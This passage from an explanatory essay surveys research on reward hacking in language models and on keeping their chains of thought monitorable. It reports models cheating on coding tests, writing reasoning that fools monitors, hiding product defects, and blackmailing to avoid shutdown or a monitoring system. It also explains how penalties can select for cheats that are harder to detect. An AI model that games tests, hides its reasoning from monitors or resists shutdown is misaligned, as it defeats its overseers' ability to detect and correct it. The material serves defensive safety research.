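
### A penalty based on an internal sign of shortcuts

Wu and Tang also looked for a sign of cheating in the models' activations without using labelled examples of cheating code. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations outside programming. In each pair, one sentence described exploiting a measure and the other described doing the job properly. For instance, a support worker might close tickets without fixing anything, or fix the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences over 60 pairs to get a *shortcut direction*, and kept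 the other 20 pairs to check it.

An answer's shortcut score measures how far its activations point in this direction. In models that learned to cheat, the average score rose with the rate of cheating. A randomly chosen cheating answer scored higher than a randomly chosen non-cheating answer 97% of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and coding style distinguished the two little better than chance, at 51 to 57%. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating less closely than the shortcut direction did.

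They then used the score to lower rewards during training. For each answer, they calculated z, the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeded the group's average. Answers at or below the average kept their full reward r. For the others, Wu and Tang tried two formulas:

- Additive: r′ = r − αz
- Multiplicative: r′ = r × (1 − α·σ(z))

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z increases from 0. The table gives the rate of cheating after training with α = 2. For comparison, it includes a penalty from a language-model judge, which was tested on only two of the models.

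| Model | No countermeasure | Judge | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 47.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | – | 47.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | – | 44.0% | 16.0% |

The multiplicative version also restored much of the models' coding ability. With it, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the LeetCode test problems, compared with 1.2% without a countermeasure and 15.2% when trained without the loophole.

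The difference between the two formulas fits the earlier arithmetic about weak penalties. Under the additive formula, a successful cheat with a reward of 3.5 and a z of 1 keeps 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure with a low shortcut score. The multiplicative formula gives the same cheat about −1.6, but with α = 1 it would give 0.94, again more than 0.5. In Wu and Tang's tests on Phi-4-mini, the cheating rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, and larger values brought little further improvement.

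The penalty also falls on honest answers because z is relative to the group. Even in a group of sixteen honest answers, some will score above the average, and with α = 2 the multiplicative formula removes their entire reward or more. But the penalty did little harm in an environment without the loophole, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the test problems with it and 15.2% without it.

The relative score is a bigger problem once cheating is widespread. If all sixteen answers cheat, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward, so the update favours them over the more detectable cheats. The same selection can produce evasion with any other detector. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during reinforcement learning, but they checked this in models trained without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the direction would still identify cheats that survived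 the penalty.

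## When training pressure makes written reasoning misleading

Most signs of cheating in the coding experiments were by-products of it. An edited test file or a telltale comment shows how the model cheated, but the model doesn't use the comment to work out its answer. A chain of thought, however, can be both a sign of cheating and part of the computation that produces it, so a model that stops writing down its plan may also lose the ability to carry it out.

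This gives a detector that reads the reasoning some natural protection against evasion. The amount of protection depends on how much the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task, which varies by task and has changed quickly during 2026.

### Reasoning that has to pass through the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) attributes the protection to the design of transformers, which almost all current language models use. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a token the model has written, so the written text serves as working memory for any calculation that needs more successive steps than the stack can perform.

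Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer can perform one step. A calculation of 300 steps, each depending on the one before, takes five passes through the layers, so the model must write something down at least four times before it finishes. Real layers don't correspond to steps this neatly, but their number still limits how many dependent steps a model can do without writing anything down. A longer calculation must therefore leave information in the text, though a reader might not recognise it.

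On easier tasks, a model may reason in writing only because training has made this a habit. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between needing to reason in writing and merely tending to. A penalty can change a tendency without reducing the task reward much, whereas a model that gives up reasoning it needs will fail more often. For the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI, considers monitoring written reasoning most effective against harms that a model can cause only through complex reasoning (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

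The property at stake is *monitorability*, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

### Three kinds of reward pair

If some rewards damage monitorability and others don't, developers would like to know which before they train. Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026) offer a way to predict this in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. They split the reward for a chain of thought c and an output o into two parts:

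R(c, o) = R_out(o) + R_text(c)

The first part depends only on the output, and the second only on the reasoning text. Developers then consider what reasoning would earn a high output reward, and how the text reward would treat that reasoning if the model wrote it openly. There are three possibilities:

- The two parts are *in conflict* if open reasoning about how to earn the output reward lowers the text reward. An example is a coding task with tests that a model can cheat, combined with a penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating.
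- They are *orthogonal* if the text reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is open. A developer might reward correct answers to maths problems and penalise reasoning that switches between languages.
- They are *aligned* if open reasoning raises the text reward. A developer might reward correct answers and add a bonus when a reader can follow the steps to the same answer.

These labels describe pairs of rewards, so the same text reward can change category when the other reward changes. For example, if the coding tests have no loophole, cheating earns no reward, and a penalty for mentioning cheating no longer gives the model a reason to hide how it passes.

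Kaufmann and colleagues classified a set of reinforcement-learning environments in this way, including a coding task, and predicted what would happen in each category. They trained language models in those environments and measured how training affected how easily the reasoning could be monitored. Conflicting rewards made it harder to monitor, as predicted, and the other two kinds did not. This agrees with OpenAI's 2025 finding on penalties for openly stated cheating, and the framework adds a reason to expect that result from some penalties on reasoning but not others.

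The models also had difficulty optimising conflicting rewards. The role of the text as working memory suggests why. In an invented example, a policy passes 90% of problems when it writes its steps openly and 40% when it leaves them out. Passing earns 1, and open reasoning costs 0.3. Open reasoning then has an expected reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for reasoning without the steps, so the policy has no incentive to hide anything. In general, leaving out the steps earns more only if

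s > w − λ

where w is the success rate with the steps written down, s is the success rate without them, and λ is the penalty. Here s must exceed 60%. A more capable model that passed 70% of problems without writing the steps would earn more by leaving them out, although the penalty is the same. Doubling the penalty to 0.6 would have this effect even on the weaker model.

The difficulty of optimising conflicting rewards is therefore only temporarily reassuring. It also makes experiments harder to interpret, because if the reasoning stays readable under a penalty, the rewards may not have been in conflict, or the model may not yet have been able to satisfy both.

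#### What the classification assumes

Developers have to classify a pair of rewards by judgement, because they need to predict which reasoning a model will use before it has learned to use it. A penalty for long reasoning is hard to classify. It seems harmless when the model is only repeating itself, but it conflicts with the output reward when the task requires long reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) lists compressed reasoning and training against a monitor among the ways a model's chain of thought can become less monitorable.

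The framework also assumes that the reward is the sum of one part for the reasoning and another for the output. But a judge may read both together and give a single mark, such as a point only when the code passes and the reasoning looks honest. That reward is a product of two conditions, so it can't be split into separate parts. Developers could still ask whether open reasoning would lower the mark, but the framework's success with summed rewards doesn't show that the answer would predict what happens in training.

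When there is no text reward (R_text = 0), the formula gives the model no direct incentive to hide its reasoning. The reasoning can still become less informative.

### When developers judge only the output

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports such a case. In two of its three environments, one using maths problems and the other the proof language Lean, a monitor's accuracy fell sharply when the model trained on the task reward alone. Adding a reward that depended on the monitor lowered accuracy further in all three. Pressure on the detector therefore contributed to the decline but wasn't its only cause. As in the LeetCode runs, part of the drop may come from a change in the mix of answers.

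*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (ICLR 2026) identifies two mechanisms behind feedback spillover. Through either one, penalizing the output can make the reasoning look safer than it is, even if developers hide the reasoning from their detectors.

Training a model's output can also change its written reasoning, because the same weights produce both. An update that teaches the model to avoid certain statements in its output may teach it to avoid them in its reasoning too.

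The other arises because the output depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Reasoning that looks safe tends to lead to an output that looks safe, and the training algorithm rewards the whole sequence. If x is the problem, the gradient of the expected reward is

E[(R_task(o) − λD(o)) × (∇log π(c|x) + ∇log π(o|x, c))]

The detector's score D depends only on the output, but it multiplies both terms in the second bracket, including the one that changes how likely the model is to write the reasoning c. The penalty therefore affects the reasoning as well as the output.

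Suppose a model can reason in two ways, with the illustrative figures below and λ = 1.

| Reasoning | Average task reward | Outputs flagged | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a shortcut | 1.0 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.7 | 20% | 0.5 |

Without the penalty, training favours the reasoning that mentions the shortcut. With it, training favours the reasoning that doesn't.

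The cleaner reasoning is accurate if the model now solves the problem honestly, and misleading if it still takes the shortcut.

#### Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning

The paper proposes a mitigation for each mechanism. For shared weights, it uses separate models for the reasoning and the output, so a penalty can change the output model without directly changing the reasoning model.

To deal with the other mechanism, it applies the output penalty only to the output. The reasoning still receives credit for the task reward, so the gradient becomes

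E[R_task(o) ∇log π(c|x) + (R_task(o) − λD(o)) ∇log π(o|x, c)]

In the table's example, reasoning that mentions the shortcut would now receive credit for 1.0 and reasoning that omits it, 0.7, so the penalty would no longer favour leaving the shortcut out.

Neither change replaces the other. If one network writes both the reasoning and the output, a penalty applied only to the output can still affect the reasoning through the shared weights. If two separate networks both receive the whole reward, the reasoning model can still learn to write whatever helps the output model avoid flags.

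Compared with ordinary training, the mitigations let developers improve monitorability or task performance without making the other worse (a Pareto improvement). This is encouraging because making reasoning more readable could have reduced task reward. However, developers who use two full-sized models must store twice as many weights and keep the two models working well together.

These mitigations also leave the task reward in place, so if a model gets more reward by cheating, training will still reinforce reasoning that leads to cheating. They are meant to keep that reasoning visible so that another detector or a person can find it.

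The results weaken a simple version of Zvi Mowshowitz's rule, because a penalty can affect the reasoning even when developers apply it only to the output.

### Control over the reasoning

A model might also hide its reasoning on purpose, which would require some control over what it writes while thinking. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of this ability in 13 reasoning models.

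The researchers took problems from five benchmarks in science, general knowledge, tool use and programming, and added an instruction about the model's reasoning to each one. The model might have to reason only in lower-case letters, avoid certain words related to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. This produced more than 13,000 tasks. A model's *controllability* was the share of cases in which its reasoning followed the instruction.

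Scores for the leading models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so they evidently understood it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, though the gain tapered off with size. Longer reasoning reduced control. Reinforcement learning also reduced it in the case the researchers followed most closely, where the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter model fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on maths problems. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automatic search for better prompts also raised scores, but the improvement carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

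OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time. It also acknowledged that following a user's instruction is only a proxy for whether a model with its own aims could shape its reasoning to avoid detection.

Low controllability offers little protection against training pressure, because training can change a model's reasoning even if the model can't change it on request. Similarly, Ofria's digital organisms had no such control but still evaded his filter. OpenAI also says that direct pressure on the chain of thought could reduce monitorability even if controllability stays low.

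### Reasoning without writing

Even a model trained without such pressure can become harder to monitor if it no longer needs to write down its reasoning. By the end of 2026, this was a larger concern than a year earlier.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* provided a baseline in December 2025. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, used three types of test:

- In intervention tests, researchers change something that affects the model's behaviour and check whether the reasoning reveals its influence.
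- Process tests measure whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning how the model reached its answer.
- Outcome-property tests measure whether the reasoning reveals some property of the result, such as cheating.

Monitoring the reasoning worked better than monitoring actions alone in practical settings. The leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, as one would expect if it records more of the computation.

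In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how different stages of a model's development affect two quantities. One was controllability, and the other was what the model can do without a chain of thought. The second improved along with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. If p_i is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of N tokens, its perplexity is

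exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and companies spend heavily to reduce it. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing out their steps.

This effect begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text and no detector scores its reasoning, so it is hard to explain as evasion. A better predictor may do more of the computation in a single forward pass. In the earlier inequality, s rises while λ is still zero.

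draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. The post asks all the leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. If it holds generally, developers can't avoid the problem merely by keeping detectors out of training, because the improvement that makes models more useful also makes written reasoning less necessary.

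OpenAI also found that some architectural changes add to the effect. draganover mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. In the 60-layer example, four loops would allow 240 successive steps instead of 60, so a 300-step calculation would need only one intermediate written token instead of four.

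The UK AI Security Institute tested this ability by giving models maths problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to an account on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026). The best earlier result among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

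Competition maths is compact, and models have trained on a great deal of it, so their performance on it doesn't show that a model can plan anything for 40 minutes without leaving a trace. A long task in an unfamiliar codebase requires a model to keep track of much more information and respond to results as they arrive. Still, the Frontier Model Forum argued in January 2026 that monitoring works best for harms that need complex reasoning, and that argument now covers fewer cases than it did then.

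Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute had warned in May that this was likely. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the institute's December results, which come from tests before release. Recent models were also better at controlling their written reasoning when asked to.

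That last result makes the March findings look less secure. In its November study, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase controllability, although its earlier example had shown reinforcement learning reducing it. The two results are compatible, since the earlier one came from a single small model learning maths. But developers can no longer count on further training to keep controllability low. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies but still expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

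### Separating pressure from ability

A chain of thought can therefore become less informative because a penalty taught the model to leave things out, or because the model got better at working without writing its reasoning down. Developers can remove the penalty or exempt the reasoning from it, but this won't help if the model no longer needs the text.

To tell the causes apart, researchers would have to vary the penalty and the model separately, and identify the cheats without using the detector. This table gives invented figures for the share of cheats that a detector catches from the reasoning.

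| | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% | 88% |
| Newer model | 70% | 45% |

Without a penalty, the detector's catch rate for cheats is 20 percentage points lower on the newer model than on the older one. Adding the penalty lowers the detection rate by another 25 points on the newer model but only 2 on the older one. A developer who had tested the penalty on the older model would have thought it almost harmless. The earlier inequality predicts this kind of interaction, because a given penalty has more effect once a model can succeed without writing its steps.

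Released models rarely allow such a clean comparison. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card (safety document) that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, quotes OpenAI as finding that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater capability, not to direct pressure on its chain of thought. The results on perplexity and the institute's maths tests make this explanation plausible.

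However, training can put indirect pressure on the reasoning even when there is no direct pressure. Developers train models such as Astra extensively on judgements of their outputs, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* shows that this can change the reasoning too. To attribute the whole decline to capability, OpenAI would need a comparison in which output penalties did not affect the reasoning.

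Developers also sometimes apply direct pressure by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that it mistakenly graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough direct pressure would reduce monitorability.

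## Defences that change what training rewards

Penalising flagged cheating leaves the task reward for cheating in place, so a policy can still get that reward by evading the detector. Other defences leave the detector's flag out of the reward. They fix the task so that cheating earns less reward, change what the model learns from a rewarded cheat, or reward the model separately for revealing what it did.

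### Closing the loophole

Once a detector has flagged a cheat, developers can fix the task that allowed it and train again without adding a penalty that the policy could learn to evade. In the LeetCode environment, they could load the real test function after the submitted code so that the submission can't replace it.

Wong and colleagues evaluated their models on problems that contained the loophole. Models trained without the loophole cheated in about 0% of evaluations, compared with 79% for those trained with it.

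Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, also used a repaired environment as a comparison. They gave 103 coding problems deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct solution would fail. A model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. In the runs where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, discovered these tricks, it eventually used them in nearly every answer. Models trained on a version without the loopholes didn't learn to cheat, and they did better on tests of wider misconduct.

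Repairing the loophole in only some problems may achieve much less than repairing it in all of them. In the illustrative table with three strategies, cheating without the sign earned 0.95 and honest work earned 0.60. If the loophole remained in a share ρ of problems and the policy couldn't tell which, cheating everywhere would earn 0.95ρ, less than honest work if ρ were below about 63%. But a policy that can recognise the unrepaired problems can cheat on those alone. The usual training algorithm compares answers to the same problem, so it reinforces cheating wherever the cheat still works, regardless of results on other problems.

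Developers also have to find the loopholes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Each problem has an exploitable checker and a secure one, and the researchers use the difference between the two rewards to measure cheating. Many of the differences came from honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker missed. A developer looking for tasks to repair would want to know about both the cheating and the missed bugs.

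EleutherAI also proposed planting easy loopholes, which it calls canaries, in a set of evaluation problems. Developers know where these loopholes are, so they can tell with certainty when a model has used one. EleutherAI reported no results for canaries, or for its related idea of removing only the easy loopholes, because its models learned to cheat too slowly in reinforcement learning.

Its fine-tuning experiments do suggest when canaries would work. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on 13 others. Without being asked to look for loopholes, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of the new ones, but Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. Both exploited about 35% when asked, so Qwen's low rate was not due to a lack of ability. If each canary were an independent trial at these rates, ten of them would catch GPT-OSS at least once 94% of the time,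 and Qwen at most 40% of the time. Canaries are therefore poor at detecting a model that has learned one particular trick and doesn't apply the idea elsewhere.

The GPT-OSS result is also a reason to restart training from an earlier version of the model after fixing a loophole, because a model that has already learned to exploit one loophole may be quicker to exploit the next.

### Permitting the cheat during training

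*Inoculation prompting* leaves the loophole open. Developers add an instruction to the training prompt that permits or requests the cheat, let the model earn its reward, and remove the instruction when people use the model. They hope the model learns to cheat only when told that it may. Cheating earns as much reward as before, but the model gains nothing by hiding it because there is no penalty to avoid.

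Some defences aim to stop cheating from leading to other misconduct. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its production coding environments also misbehaved much more widely. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged work, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Three measures reduced this wider misconduct: preventing the cheating (for example, through a penalty with perfect labels), varied safety training with human feedback, and inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny describe inoculation as the most reliable of the measures Anthropic tested.

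They repeated the experiment in their own environment, with training prompts that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They combined ten measures of misconduct into one score, where higher is worse. Eight came from an automated auditor that stages difficult conversations. The other two tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Across five runs, models that had learned to cheat without the added sentence scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models, which were trained with the sentence, scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

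Another replication found no clear benefit from inoculation. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat consistently, but only some models and runs showed wider misconduct. A prompt that asked the model to cheat led to the most misconduct on average. In a reply to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error make it hard to conclude much from this. If cheating rarely leads to wider misconduct, an experiment can't show whether inoculation prevents it.

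#### Whether the cheating itself stops

Results also differ on the other aim, which is to stop the model from cheating once the instruction is gone. *Countdown-Code* tested inoculation on two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time with the instruction in the prompt and almost never without it.

In the December 2025 LeetCode benchmark, by contrast, inoculation gave only modest protection, and results varied greatly between runs with the same prompt. Once the prompt was removed, some models rarely cheated, while others cheated almost as much as models that had not been inoculated. The most protective prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and then described the loophole. It also harmed the model's coding the most, possibly because a model that cheats during training gets little practice at solving problems.

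A simplified calculation suggests why a more explicit prompt might protect better. Suppose a model cheats once in a thousand answers without an inoculation prompt. If the prompt doesn't change that rate, training has to multiply the odds of cheating by about 99,000 to reach 99%. If the prompt already makes the model cheat half the time, a factor of 99 is enough. If, pessimistically, the whole increase in odds carries over to ordinary prompts, the model would cheat in 99% of ordinary answers after training with the ineffective prompt, but in only 9% after training with the effective one.

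Inoculation is most useful against loopholes developers haven't found, because they can usually close any loophole they can describe to the model. But for those they haven't found, they can only give the model a general permission.

#### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Removing the instruction may not be enough if other prompts resemble it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples, such as insecure code and obvious lies, with inoculation prompts attached. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt had a similar form to the inoculation prompt, even if that prompt was innocent or had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so the effect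 may be weaker there than in ordinary fine-tuning, though the study didn't test reinforcement learning.

Their experiments with a different remedy, mixing harmless examples into the bad ones, show that a standard test can miss much of the remaining misalignment. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When the prompt also told it to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles code, the rate was 25.0%.

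A coding assistant could easily encounter such a trigger, because a user who types "just make the tests pass" gives nearly the same instruction as one of the LeetCode inoculation prompts. Developers who evaluate an inoculated model therefore need to test it on prompts that resemble the training prompt, as well as ordinary ones.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews attempts to make the trigger narrower. One adds a password to the inoculation prompt, so that developers can block the password when people use the model. The paper also cites a finding that part of the benefit comes from training with any fixed prompt, whether or not it permits anything. If so, experiments need a comparison with a neutral prompt to measure the effect of the permission itself. Anthropic's risk reports describe inoculation as part of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

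### Teaching the reason behind a rule

Developers can also treat a detected fault as evidence that the model hasn't learned a general principle, and teach it that principle. In the best-documented example, which doesn't involve cheating on tests, Anthropic found that Claude models sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this.

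The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, had the model respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it had not taken the unethical option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right behaviour.

The researchers then changed how they produced the examples by instructing the model to think carefully about its role, act openly and respect established rules as it responded. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting answers more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. The explanations were in the visible answer, not the private chain of thought, so this method did not train on the text that developers use for monitoring.

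In the most efficient examples, which were also the least like the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations gave the same improvement as training on much larger sets of dilemmas in which the AI itself had to act. The model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the misconduct rate after training was 19%, so the quality of the explanation mattered a great deal.

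#### The gap between the test and the audits

Training on test-like dilemmas lowered misconduct on the test but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

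No detector penalised the model here, and it may not have concealed anything. It learned to behave well in one kind of situation, the kind used in the test. For developers, the effect is still much like evasion, because the test score improves while most of the fault remains. On the audits, the model trained on the conversations about other people's dilemmas had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour among the experimental models.

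Training on texts about the constitution, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks meant to discourage harmful behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

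The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why they are cautious. Teaching principles changes π₀, the policy that enters reinforcement learning, but not the rewards. In the earlier example with β = 0.02, signless cheating ended up 73 times as likely as honest work. A fall from 22% to 3% cuts the odds ninefold. If the teaching cut the initial odds of signless cheating by the same factor, the cheating would still end up eight times as likely as honest work. With β = 0.1, honest work was far more likely than signless cheating even without the teaching.

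#### Beliefs that don't carry over

A model can also endorse a principle that has little influence on what it learns next. Jose and Stastny tried to replace the inoculation prompt by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. Afterwards, the model defended this view when questioned directly, in debates and under hostile prompts. They then let it learn to cheat.

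The model's wider misconduct was worse than if it had never seen the documents. The four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the untreated models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the researchers used other documents to link reward hacking with a particular style of ethical reasoning, models that learned to cheat adopted that style. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

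They tested a single model, and their document training was probably small compared with Anthropic's. But the result suggests that developers can't reliably check whether training on a principle has worked by asking the model what it believes.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

A penalty can lead a model to write honest-sounding reasoning and then cheat, so the reasoning reveals little about the output. Bakker and Anwar, with Christos Louizos and David Krueger, reward the model for making its reasoning more informative about its output, without telling it which outputs are bad.

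Their measure is *conditional mutual information*, written I(O; Z | X). This is how much the chain of thought Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the prompt X. To estimate it, they sample n answers to the same prompt. For the output o_i and its reasoning z_i, the reward is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the length of the output. The first logarithm measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning, and the other measures how likely it is on average after all the reasoning texts in the group.

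Suppose there are four answers, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the bracketed term equals log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the term would be zero. When reasoning describes a general solution but the code after it only lists the expected results, the reasoning is likely to score poorly, because the same code could follow almost any reasoning.

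Bakker and Anwar add two safeguards. They cap the reward so that the most informative quarter of the reasoning texts in a group all earn the same amount and training concentrates on the rest. They also limit how far the model can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. Without that limit, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

#### Three models with damaged reasoning

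The method was tested on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, had been trained to reason in as few words as possible. On a set of hard science questions, its score from a judge for complete and readable reasoning had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24%. Rewarding longer reasoning did about as well in this setting, so this setting provides the weakest evidence for the method.

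The coding result is more impressive. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to pass the visible tests dishonestly while writing reasoning that fooled a monitor. The table shows the results after the researchers trained it further with no reward for passing tests.

| Further training | Answers that cheat | Honest passes | Cheats the monitor catches | Other answers it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
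| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Informative reasoning, no limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Informative reasoning, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method lowers the chance that an unflagged answer is a cheat from about 86% to 19%. Most of that improvement comes from the drop in cheating, since the monitor still misses more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

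Cheating fell even though nothing in the reward referred to it. To find out why, the researchers combined reasoning from one version of the model with code from the other. The gain came mainly from the new reasoning. The original model could already write correct code after reasoning of that kind, and further training made it produce such reasoning more often.

The third model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that acted as a customer-support agent. It had been trained on documents that taught it to hide product defects, and on others that described a monitor looking for signs of concealment. After the new training, it denied a defect in 24.5% of cases instead of 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of its denials instead of 39.5%.

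#### When cheating still earns a reward

Those recoveries took place after cheating was no longer rewarded, which is an easier setting than the one developers face during ordinary training. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, added the informativeness reward to a task reward and a monitor's penalty. On the coding task, the model stopped cheating during training. It never began cheating on a maths task that accepted any negative number as correct. In the proof language Lean, where it could submit trivial statements that passed the checker, it cheated less but did not stop.

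The reward changes the calculation about hidden reasoning from the previous section. Leaving out the steps earned more when s > w − λ, where s and w are the success rates without and with written steps. If informative reasoning earns a bonus b and evasive reasoning earns none, the condition becomes

s > w − λ + b

If w is 90%, the penalty λ is 0.3 and the bonus b is 0.2, a model would earn more reward by hiding its steps only if it could solve more than 80% of problems without writing them. Without the bonus, the threshold would be 60%. A model that can do nearly everything without written reasoning would still exceed the threshold, unless the bonus were at least as large as the penalty.

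Informative reasoning may also reveal the wrong things. If Y records whether an output is a cheat, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first term on the right is what a monitor needs. The other covers everything else the reasoning reveals about the output, such as which variable names the code will use. The reward counts both equally, so a policy could earn it without helping the monitor. In Lean, the reward and the monitor's accuracy were only weakly related, which may be why the method worked less well there.

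A policy could also try to raise the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. The earlier paper tested this by telling GPT-OSS-120B how the reward worked. With one version of the prompt, the share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The estimated information rose by about a quarter, but the model also answered more questions correctly, so copying may not have caused the rise. A judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of cases. In the later experiments, removing copied answers from the reasoning hardly changed monitors' performance.

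The method gives a policy no particular monitor to learn to evade. But Bakker and Anwar say researchers still need to test whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

A *confession* is a report that the model writes after its answer, for which it earns a reward of its own. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

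1. The model answers the user and receives its usual reward.
2. A further message asks it to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it met each one, and note anything it was unsure about.
3. A separate reward model scores only the honesty and completeness of this report.

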